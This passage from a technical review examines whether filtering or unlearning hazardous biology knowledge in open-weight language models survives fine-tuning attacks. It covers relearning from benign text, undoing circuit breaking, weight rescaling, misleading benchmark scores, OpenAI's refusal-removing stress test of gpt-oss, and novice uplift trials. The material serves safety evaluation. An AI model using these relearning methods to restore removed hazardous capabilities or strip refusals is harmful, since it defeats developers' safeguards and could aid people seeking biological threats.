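guaranteed steps ≤ smallest recovery time among all the rescaled versions

Even so, a useful guarantee remains possible, because every version might recover slowly. The paper therefore constructs a model that has no information of either kind and recovers in one step.

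The input x is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the correct answer is x itself. The model outputs a × x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it outputs zero for every input, which reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker trains with the loss ½(ax − x)², which equals ½(a − 1)² because x² is always 1. The gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step at a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, and the model then answers every question correctly.

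The example also counts as perfect filtering, because a can be a weight that no training data affected. The model can even have a second, separate weight that learned something useful from harmless data. Zero information alone therefore cannot guarantee, for every such model, that an attacker needs more than one step.

A small change gives the opposite result. Let the output be a × b × x again, and compare the weights (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both models output zero and contain no information about the answer. From (0, 1), one step at a learning rate of 1 reaches (1, 1) and perfect answers. From (0, 0), both gradients are zero and gradient descent never moves. The information is the same, but one recovery time is a single step and the other is infinite. (The second model isn't secure either, because an attacker could change the weights slightly by hand before training.)

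Rosati and colleagues also ran a version of this with a language model, the 160-million-parameter Pythia. They froze the model and added a small set of layers for sorting news articles into four topics. One set of weights in those layers was zero at release, so the layers passed on nothing about the article. They then varied the scale of the frozen weights feeding into that set and counted the steps until the model sorted 70% of articles correctly.

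| Scale of the frozen weights | Median steps to 70% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | over 500 |

These models gave identical outputs at release. The learning rate was fixed at 0.1. Scaling the frozen weights by s has exactly the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s², so an attacker who divides the learning rate by s² gets the top row's result at every scale above zero.

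### What the one-step example leaves open

The example refutes a guarantee for all models, but it doesn't show that real filtered models recover quickly. Its input already contains the answer, so the model only has to pass it on. The name of a virus doesn't contain facts about it, so a model that has never seen those facts must get them from the attack data or work them out from related knowledge. Recovery in a single step also depends on a well-chosen learning rate.

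Neither measure of information covers everything that helps an attacker. The first tracks only the influence of the documents that the filter removed, not what the model learned from neighbouring subjects. Rosati and colleagues saw how much general learning can help in a test with BERT-Tiny, a small language model. They trained it to recognise two kinds of news article and then to scramble its representation of them. The scrambled model needed 252 steps on average to recover. A model with the same pretraining that had never been trained on the task needed only 75 steps to learn it, and a randomly initialised model still hadn't learned it after 1,000.

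The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model without the lesson was also much worse at the news categories the scrambled model had kept. But it shows that a model can quickly learn a task it wasn't specifically trained on. Rescaling one scrambled model cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25. This result comes from a single seed, and both versions did best at the highest of the three learning rates tested, so a higher rate might have narrowed the difference.

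Recovery time can also vary when the information and the representation both stay fixed. In another of the paper's constructions, a one-weight model is trained on one harmful example and many harmless ones, and only the harmful example's position in the training order changes. Each later harmless example shrinks the harmful example's effect on the weight without erasing it, so the sign of the weight always reveals the harmful answer. When the harmful example comes earlier, the weight ends up closer to zero and the attacker has to move it further. But if the attacker uses the original learning rate, the order changes the recovery time by at most one step.

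The paper proves an upper bound on the number of steps an attack needs to reach the threshold, assuming each step closes at least a fixed share of the remaining gap. This bound helps identify weak models, but it can't certify that a model is strong. That would require a limit on how much progress any allowed attack can make at each step until it reaches the threshold, which the paper doesn't provide.

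Developers could themselves try rescaling a model's weights before release to make ordinary training unstable. Rosati and colleagues tested this in the earlier paper and found that, with extreme enough scaling, models collapsed under every ordinary learning rate they tried. They also proved that an attacker who recognises the method can undo it by enlarging the model. On a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the strongest version increased the parameter count about tenfold and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

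## The quality and cost of the attacker's data

Rescaling a model's weights changes how fast it learns from a given text. Changing the text can matter even more, but counts of training steps, tokens and FLOPs don't reflect what the text is about.

Suppose three attackers each train on 100 million tokens. The first has 100 million tokens of papers on the removed subject. The second has only 10 million and goes through them ten times. The third has 100 million tokens of mixed web text, a tenth of it on the subject. All three runs cost the same to compute, but they differ in

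distinct relevant tokens = total tokens ÷ passes × share on the subject

which is 100 million for the first attacker and 10 million for each of the others. Even this count gives a false sentence the same weight as a true one, and it leaves out how closely the text matches the test. Repetition can also do harm. In Hu and colleagues' attack on TOFU models, doubling the run from 30 to 60 steps halved the success rate.

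### Ordinary text as an attack

O'Brien and colleagues repeated their 10,000-step attack with WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology papers, and kept all other settings the same. The models with circuit breaking, alone or combined with latent adversarial training, quickly regained their biology scores. The filtered models' scores didn't change.

Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights, and almost any further training seems to disturb whatever blocks it. A filtered model never learned the facts, so the attacker's text has to supply them. Training on the same encyclopaedia articles was more than enough to undo circuit breaking but did not help against filtering.

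O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attack with harmless text takes exceptionally little effort, because the attacker needs no material on the subject. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, and a company could undo circuit breaking this way without meaning to.

The researchers also mixed WikiText into the biology papers, but the mixture worked no better than the papers alone. Ordinary text could have helped because it may preserve a model's general ability during training on a narrow subject. The researchers give no scores or proportions for the mixed runs, so it's unclear how close the two attacks were.

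### Subject and sentence form

Text on the removed subject would seem to be the most useful for attacking an unlearned model. BLUR, a benchmark for relearning from harmless text, appeared to confirm this. It sorted attack texts into three levels of relevance. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels, the top level described Harry Potter, the middle level covered wizards and magic more generally, and the bottom level was "Lorem ipsum" filler. The model recovered more of what it had unlearned when the attack text was more relevant.

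*Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces much of this pattern to the way BLUR ran its attacks. Each attack made one pass through its text, and the texts differed in length, so some models received more updates than others. BLUR also scored the models only at the end of the pass, although recovery rose and fell during it. When the researchers gave every attack the same number of steps and kept its best score, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even the filler restored about as much as the other two levels.

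The result for the filler calls for some caution because the score, ROUGE-L, can rise when a damaged model merely goes back to writing ordinary sentences. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the original model's answer.

A stricter test used TOFU, where an answer counted only if it contained an author's exact full name. The researchers made Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten authors, then asked for their names by giving details such as a birthplace and birth date. One attack text contained all the other questions about the same authors. The second asked for full names, but those of authors the model was supposed to remember. To compare the form of the sentences, the researchers used

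similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sentence into the other ÷ length of the longer sentence)

where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first text and 0.45 for the second.

After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, long training on the first text recovered no names, although in the paper's printed example that text contains the name the attacker wants. A few updates on the second text did recover names. Gradient ascent had apparently suppressed the answers to one kind of question, and training on similar questions removed the suppression.

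This kind of practice should help a filtered model much less, because such a model has no suppressed answers to release. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their weakly filtered model and the unfiltered baseline on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, about 36 million tokens, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. On the biology questions without shortcuts, the filtered model rose from 33.9% to 35.8% and the baseline from 43.6% to 45.6%, so the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

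### Removed text, paraphrases and substitutes

Chen and colleagues compared several attack texts on small models that had unlearned 400 of the 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in the TOFU benchmark. Each attack trained the model for one pass through the text at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The table gives extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete more of the removed answers.

| Attack text | Reference model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
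|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the attack) | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Retained text only | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Removed text only | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Paraphrases of the removed text | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| Removed and retained text in equal parts | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.101 |
| All the removed and retained text | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |

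One more mixture, removed text with general text, took NPO only to 0.099.

Chen and colleagues conclude that access to the removed examples makes an attack strong, and that indirect substitutes recover far less. The table supports this only in part, because the removed text recovered almost nothing by itself, leaving RMU at 0.038 compared with 0.037 for paraphrases. Only the last row passes the paper's 0.10 rule for an effective attack. The experiment therefore can't show whether paraphrases are a poor substitute for the originals.

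As with BLUR, the attacks differed in length. One pass covers 400 pairs with the removed text alone and 4,000 with the retained text added. Length can't be the whole explanation, because training on the retained text alone, which has 3,600 pairs, also recovered almost nothing. Ten passes through the removed text would help to separate the effect of length from that of the data, but the paper doesn't include that run.

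The same three attacks gave very different results on other models treated with RMU.

| RMU model | Before | Retained text | Removed text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, as above | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.038 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, another version | 0.056 | 0.291 | 0.420 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.034 | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.810 |

On the second model, 400 direct examples were enough for a large recovery. On the third, neither text restored many answers alone, but the two together restored most of them. An evaluator therefore can't assign each text a fixed value per token and add the values up.

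O'Brien and colleagues got no such benefit from mixing their texts. Their attack already ran for 10,000 steps, so it didn't need extra text to lengthen it. WikiText also resembles the test much less than TOFU's retained questions do.

### False papers and overlap with the test

Even false text can raise test scores, as O'Brien and colleagues found while trying to strengthen their filter. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of the WMDP biology papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with constant references to school-level cell biology. They added the false papers to the last phase of training, hoping that a filtered model would learn the errors. Fine-tuning attacks became slightly less effective on multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests the false papers raised scores more often than they lowered them.

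The researchers suspect that the models learned to exploit shortcuts in the questions from training on text resembling biology. The rewriting may also have left some correct statements in place. In either case, a higher score after training on biology text doesn't prove the model learned correct biology from it.

The overlap between the attack text and the test also depends on the subject. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on an unlearning method, searched each subject's forget set for words of seven or more letters from the correct WMDP answers. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions.

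Many of these matches are coincidences. In one, the correct answer mentions a "special character" in a password, and the forget set has the word "specially" in a passage about graphics memory. Of the five cybersecurity matches the researchers inspected, only one reflected shared knowledge. They estimate from this that a model could learn the answers to 10 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions from the forget set.

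Five matches are too few to support such a narrow range. With one success in five, the true share could be from almost zero to about 70% of the matches, or up to a third of all the questions. The researchers inspected no biology matches. The full biology forget set has 24,453 documents, compared with 1,000 for cybersecurity, so it should also produce more accidental matches.

The difference between the subjects is still plausible, because the benchmark's developers drew on some of the biology papers to write the questions. A million tokens of forget-set text would then raise test scores more in biology than in cybersecurity, even if unlearning had worked equally well in both models.

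### The tokens that matter most

Even within a collection of relevant papers, a few tokens can have most of the effect. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify those tokens. They used LoRA to fine-tune the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, 85% from the WMDP biology papers and the rest from the text used in the model's last training phase. Each step covered 131,072 tokens, so the run took about 1,000 steps.

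They then used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through a training run. It calculates how the final loss on the biology questions would have changed if each training token had counted for slightly more or less. In a separate check on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, the method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the results of retraining.

To test the scores on the biology model, Quirke and colleagues retrained it twice, each time leaving out a tenth of the tokens, or about 13 million. Leaving out the most influential tenth raised the loss on the evaluation by 0.062, about 21 times the 0.003 increase from leaving out a random tenth.

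That factor is uncertain. The paper gives no error bars, and if the true effect of a random removal were 0.006, the factor would be about 10. The researchers also appear to have measured the loss on the same questions they used to choose the tokens, which biases the comparison in favour of the chosen tokens. The absolute effect was small. If the loss is the average of −log p over the correct answers, an increase of 0.062 means about 6% less probability for a typical answer.

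If the effects of the tokens added up, the random removal would imply that the whole text had lowered the loss by about 0.03. The top tenth alone accounts for 0.062, so the other nine tenths would have made the model slightly worse at the questions. More likely, at least part of the difference arises because the papers repeat one another, so removing a random passage has little effect when the same facts appear elsewhere. In either case, the total of 130 million tokens is a poor measure of how much useful text the attack contained.

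Quirke and colleagues removed the 13 million influential tokens but don't report training on them alone, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could succeed with only those tokens. A fact may be hard to learn without the sentences around it. They also had to complete the full run before they could rank the tokens, so a report that counted only the best 13 million would leave out most of the work.

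### Whether data is the bottleneck

If tokens differ this much in value, finding good ones may take most of the attacker's money and time. O'Brien and colleagues also expect this, noting that the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000 to make. They infer that a good collection could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time to assemble. WMDP is also a fairly harmless stand-in, so a hazardous collection might be much harder to assemble.

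If this is right, the usual units leave out nearly all of the cost. One run of the 10,000-step attack costs a few hundred dollars in processor time. Adding $20,000 for data would make computing only 1 or 2% of the total.

However, the $200,000 figure is weak evidence for this. Li and colleagues give it as the cost of developing an early version of the benchmark with 4,157 questions, or about $48 a question. The money paid for experts to write multiple-choice questions, and Li and colleagues don't mention collecting papers when they state the cost. An attacker needs some way to check the results, but doesn't need thousands of original exam questions to train a model.

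The papers in the biology forget set were already on PubMed, so the developers had to select the text but not write it. Anything a pretraining filter removes also existed already, since it must have been in the developer's collection. Unpublished details would be harder for an attacker to find, but their scarcity doesn't add to the protection from filtering, because an unfiltered model wouldn't have learned them from its training text either.

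Selecting the text still takes expertise, and researchers have treated the results as sensitive. Li and colleagues didn't publish the keyword list they used to separate the two sets of biology papers, and give the forget set only to registered users. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed, as a precaution. These decisions suggest both groups think a sorted collection would help an attacker more than the same documents scattered across the web.

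Language models can write some of the attacker's data, though rewriting existing documents doesn't add new facts. GPT-4 wrote the background passages that Hu and colleagues used to restore unlearned WMDP knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite 15,231 biology papers as lectures, exams and articles, which gave them about 45,800 additional documents to make their filter's training examples more varied.

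An attacker could get those facts from a model that can write accurate hazardous text from its own knowledge, but someone with access to such a model would have much less reason to retrain a filtered one. An attacker without expertise would also struggle to recognise mistakes in the text. Claude wrote one version of its false papers to fool non-experts, and a model can make similar errors without being told to.

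The available measurements don't establish how much of a barrier data is to an attacker. Establishing this would require measuring how much a filtered model recovers as the number and quality of distinct documents vary, with the number of training steps held fixed. O'Brien and colleagues call the relationship between the effort of building such a dataset and the success of training on it "not well understood".

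The attacks with biology papers and with WikiText show that the subject of the text matters for a filtered model, but they don't show how many papers an attacker would need or what collecting them would cost.

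## Whether benchmark scores track recovered capability

Every model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers scored higher on the WMDP biology questions afterwards. Some of that rise may come from biology the models learned from the papers, and some from better guessing. The two are hard to separate because a model can answer many WMDP questions without knowing the subject.

### Answering without the question

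O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. That is better than their strongly filtered model, which scored 39.9% at release, and not far below the unfiltered baseline's 52.8%. If fine-tuning taught the filtered model only to choose the longest option, its recovered fraction would be

(46 − 39.9) ÷ (52.8 − 39.9) = 0.47

and the attack would seem to have restored almost half of what the filter removed.

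To find the questions with shortcuts, the researchers gave three larger models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its reported training cutoff is three months before WMDP's release. All three models were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed independently.

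Removing those 405 leaves a cleaned set of 868 questions. Some shortcuts remain, because a question was removed only if all three models answered it correctly. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 70B got about 34% of the remaining questions right without seeing them, while OLMo 2 32B got about 27%, close to chance.

### The filter's effect on the cleaned questions

Guessing accounts for 25 points of every multiple-choice score, so it helps to ask what share of the baseline's above-chance accuracy the filter removed:

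share removed = (baseline − filtered) ÷ (baseline − 25)

| Questions | Unfiltered baseline | Strong filter | Gap in points | Share removed, strong filter | Share removed, weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 | 46% | 42% |
| The 405 shortcut questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 24.2 | 50% | 34% |
| The 868 cleaned questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 8.5 | 47% | 51% |

Cleaning the test of shortcuts cuts the strong filter's gap by a third, from 12.9 points to 8.5, but the share the filter removes stays near 47%. Shortcuts therefore don't fully explain the filter's effect.

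The two shares agree more closely than the data justify, and "about half" is as precise as these numbers allow. Sampling error could move the cleaned share by about ten percentage points. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the strong filter's scores on the two subsets average 39.3%, not 39.9%. EleutherAI's own list of scores, which puts the cleaned gap at 7.6 points, gives a share of 42%. The weak filter's share rises from 42% to 51% on the cleaned questions, where the weak filter does slightly better than the strong one.

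Knowledge of biology also helps with the shortcut questions. The strongly filtered model lost half of the baseline's above-chance accuracy on them. Picking out the one plausible statement among four is probably easier for a model that knows the field. Some of these questions may also be easy. Dropping the shortcut questions therefore excludes some real knowledge from the score along with the guessing.

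### Hiding the options

In the completion test, the researchers hide the list of options, run the model once for each one and calculate

score of an option = (1 ÷ n) × sum of log p(token), over the option's n tokens

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the question and the earlier part of the option. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by n stops long options from losing merely because they contain more tokens to predict. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the options, which left 1,076.

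On this test, the strong filter removed all of the baseline's above-chance accuracy, and the weak filter removed about 84%. The strongly filtered model has therefore lost half or all of its measurable knowledge, depending on the test format.

Every model does worse on completions, and the test can miss differences that multiple choice detects, so the completion result shouldn't be treated as the true one. Google's Gemma-3 4B scored 52.4% on the cleaned multiple-choice questions, nine points above the unfiltered baseline, but both scored about 36% on completions. A string of common words can get a higher average probability than a correct but rare gene name, and a model gets no credit for knowing the fact in other words. A completion score at chance is therefore good evidence that a model can't produce the answer in the expected wording, but weaker evidence that it knows nothing useful about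 the subject.

Free-form answers would avoid both the visible options and the fixed wording, but someone has to grade them. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that researchers have so far tested capability removal mostly by multiple choice. The format can also determine whether an attack is judged successful, as it did for Hu and colleagues' relearned RMU models.

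### Gains that need no recovered knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues searched for one fixed change to a model's activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied that change throughout the test. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their completion scores.

The attack can't have taught the models much biology. The correct letters for 32 four-option questions carry only 64 bits of information, far too little to encode the facts behind hundreds of other questions. The gain came from something already in the models, either related biology or a general ability to spot likely answers. Completion scores stayed flat, which makes the second explanation more likely.

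The false biology papers also raised some scores, perhaps partly because of the instructions Claude received for writing them. For the subtler version, Claude was told to change only material at college level or above, so basic biology stayed correct by design. For the cruder version, it was told to keep each paragraph's main subject, so a model could still pick up some of the field's vocabulary.

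Accurate papers contain that vocabulary too, so some of the gain from an ordinary attack may not come from the facts in them. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a filtered model on the accurate papers and another on the false ones. The difference between their gains would be a rough estimate of the effect of the facts alone, although the false papers could also lower the second copy's score by teaching errors. O'Brien and colleagues didn't report this comparison.

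Practice with the test format added about 2 points to the scores of both the baseline and the weakly filtered model, so the researchers attribute the filtered model's low score to a lack of knowledge about the subject. But for the filtered model, those 2 points also equal a recovered fraction of 0.20. The last phase of pretraining had already included 28.6 million instruction-following documents, so a model with less earlier practice might have gained more.

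A better control is a reference model that never had the knowledge, like the one Chen and colleagues used. *SHRED* includes one in its relearning test on TOFU. Each attack trained a model for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 removed question-and-answer pairs, and the researchers measured how well it answered questions about the removed authors. The reference model's score rose by 0.05, which must have come from the attack data. The unlearned models' scores rose by 0.67 for RMU, 0.47 for NPO and 0.15 for the paper's own method. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives a better estimate of how much knowledge the attack restored, and removes a third of the apparent recovery for the paper's method.

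WMDP has no equally clean reference because its questions cover a whole field instead of a fixed list of facts. *SHRED* also points out that the forget set omits some concepts the questions test. An attacker could therefore learn everything in the forget set and still miss some answers, which would make the safeguard look stronger than it is. Gaps in the attack text can thus make a single WMDP score understate recovery, while better guessing can make it overstate recovery.

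### Perplexity and virulence in a filtered genome model

Loss and perplexity avoid multiple-choice shortcuts, but they can also fail to track useful capability. In *DETER*, a filtered model matched the baseline's loss on medical papers without getting better at medical questions. The same problem appears in models that don't process language.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts DNA sequences as a language model predicts text. Its developers had trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on such genomes and tested how well it predicted viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence (how deadly a strain is, measured in laboratory mice).

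Some of the tests used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations to predict a measured quantity. A probe can detect information that the model's ordinary output doesn't show.

| Test | Filtered model as released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, species left out of the training text | Higher than on harmless sequences | Down to the harmless level within 50 steps |
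| Perplexity, whole genus left out | Higher than on harmless sequences | About 20% lower after 1,000 steps in one virus family, no significant fall after 2,000 in another |
| Mutation effects, from the model's output | Correlation of 0.034 | 0.164 after 2,000 steps |
| Mutation effects, from a probe | Correlation of about 0.16 | Almost unchanged |
| Virulence, from a probe | Correlation of up to 0.46 | About 5% higher at best |

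The first two rows show how much recovery time depends on how closely the test resembles the attack text. The model quickly learned to predict a species whose close relatives were in the training text. When the researchers left out the whole genus, the next level above species, the model improved slowly or not at all. Two papers could therefore both report "perplexity on viral genomes" and reach opposite conclusions about the filter.

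In another experiment, perplexity dropped sharply within 100 steps, but virulence prediction barely changed. Wei and colleagues conclude that perplexity may be a poor guide to what a model encodes about virulence. Counting steps until perplexity recovered would have made the attack look very short, even though it hardly helped the model predict virulence.

The virulence result has serious limits, though. The researchers fitted the probe to only 37 strains and tested it on 332, all of the same type of influenza, and the 0.46 is the best result from any layer. They had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so it's unclear whether filtering had lowered virulence prediction and therefore whether fine-tuning had anything to restore. The result may also be flat because a probe can learn little from 37 examples.

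Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no genome training, did moderately well on the same test. Evo 2's best correlation was 77% higher than Llama's, which puts Llama's at about 0.26. The comparison supports the claim that Evo 2's activations contain some relevant information, but it also shows how much a probe can extract from sequence patterns without specialised knowledge.

The mutation tests show a different error. Judged by its output, the released model had almost no ability to rank mutations, with a correlation of 0.034. A probe on the same weights reached about 0.16, close to what the output reached after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. A developer who relied on the output would have overestimated how much the filter removed, and an evaluator who tracked only the output during fine-tuning would have credited the attack with an ability that was already accessible. All these correlations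 are low, and Wei and colleagues don't claim that the model poses a real-world threat.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Tests that resemble practical work are one response to these problems. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how capable a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns high scores on the tasks a model attempts. One stage rewarded compliance with harmful requests. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialised problems.

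The training material included the WMDP biology and chemistry sets, so a WMDP score could no longer measure what the attacked model knew. The researchers used other tests, several of which require more than recalling facts. In one, experts described laboratory procedures they had carried out themselves, introduced an error into each and asked what had gone wrong. They chose procedures that weren't available online, so a model couldn't find the solution by searching.

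The attacked model did well on written biology questions but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It averaged about the same as o3 on four outside tests. Because a model can match or exceed experts on one kind of biology test and fall well short on another, no single score describes how much capability an attack produced.

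Some of the gains had little to do with knowledge. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A reader who saw only the two models' scores might think that training had created the ability. Wallace and colleagues therefore also report scores for a version trained only to stop refusing. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals.

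The study is a demanding check on a particular release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the attacked model did not reach the "High" threshold. For biology, a model meets that threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. But most of the tests behind the judgement were harmless proxies for steps in that process.

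OpenAI's study of gpt-oss provides little evidence about the effort needed to undo filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but it had no unfiltered version of the model for comparison. The researchers instead compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology datasets had not been halved. The two models also had similar results on biology, so using less biology text seems to have had little effect. That doesn't show that filtering is ineffective, because halving a dataset leaves many copies of common facts, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

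Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that training on the documents their filter removed might have produced further gains, but they didn't test this. This attack matters most for filtering and is the closest to O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning on biology papers. Without results from it, or a curve of capability against training compute, readers can't convert the result into a recovery time.

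### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even a realistic written test measures what the model can do, whereas the "High" threshold concerns what a person can do with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured what people can do with such help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model a dual-use virology workflow.

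The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

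Completion was much rarer than Hong and colleagues had planned for, which was 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the rates they observed, they estimate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard two-sided test would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Language models may have helped with the less demanding outcomes. Of the people with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less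 weight than the planned comparison.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Their 57 novices attempted biology problems from eight benchmarks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

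The two studies used several of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models probably don't explain the contrast. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, and a wrong answer may waste days of work before anyone notices it. In the trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Even on computer-based tasks, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the models alone. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with the model, because the novice may not get its best answer and the answer they do get may not work in practice.

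Neither study tested a filtered model or one that an attacker had restored. If a complete model adds little to a novice's chance of success, restoring the missing knowledge to a filtered one may also add little, but the trial is too small to establish that premise. This inference does not cover experts, who can recognise bad advice and may need help with only one step. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools and more practised users could increase the benefit.

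### Looking up the missing facts

Both groups in the laboratory trial could search the web, so the trial measures what a language model adds for someone who can already look up facts. Recovery studies, by contrast, usually test what a model can answer from its weights alone. Their results may be weak evidence of what a model can do when it can search.

In O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, putting an abstract in the prompt brought the filtered models almost to the baseline's level without further training. A filter can therefore withstand 10,000 training steps, as measured by a closed-book test, even though the same model can already answer open-book questions.

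The open-book score probably overstates how much searching would help, because each prompt contained the right abstract. A real attacker would have to find it, and might not recognise it among misleading ones. It is also unclear how hard the questions were. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but they asked Claude to write challenging questions that require deep understanding and background knowledge. If the questions were trivial, the test measured little more than whether the model could copy an answer from the prompt.

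Documents alone may not help an attacker much either. In the trial, 71 of the 76 people who could search but had no language model failed to complete the core tasks. Adding a language model didn't clearly change that, though it may have helped people get further. The remaining risk is that a model could interpret documents its user couldn't interpret alone. Neither WMDP nor a test that gives the model an abstract containing the answer measures this.

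Evaluators could test whether search makes up for filtered knowledge by giving a filtered model, an attacked copy and the unfiltered baseline the same search tool and the same problems, with no documents selected in advance. If all three did equally well, filtering would offer little protection on those problems, however many fine-tuning steps it took to restore the missing knowledge. If the filtered model did worse, the gap would show how much of the lost performance search could not recover. Evaluators could then attack the filtered model with increasing amounts of training to see how quickly that gap closes.
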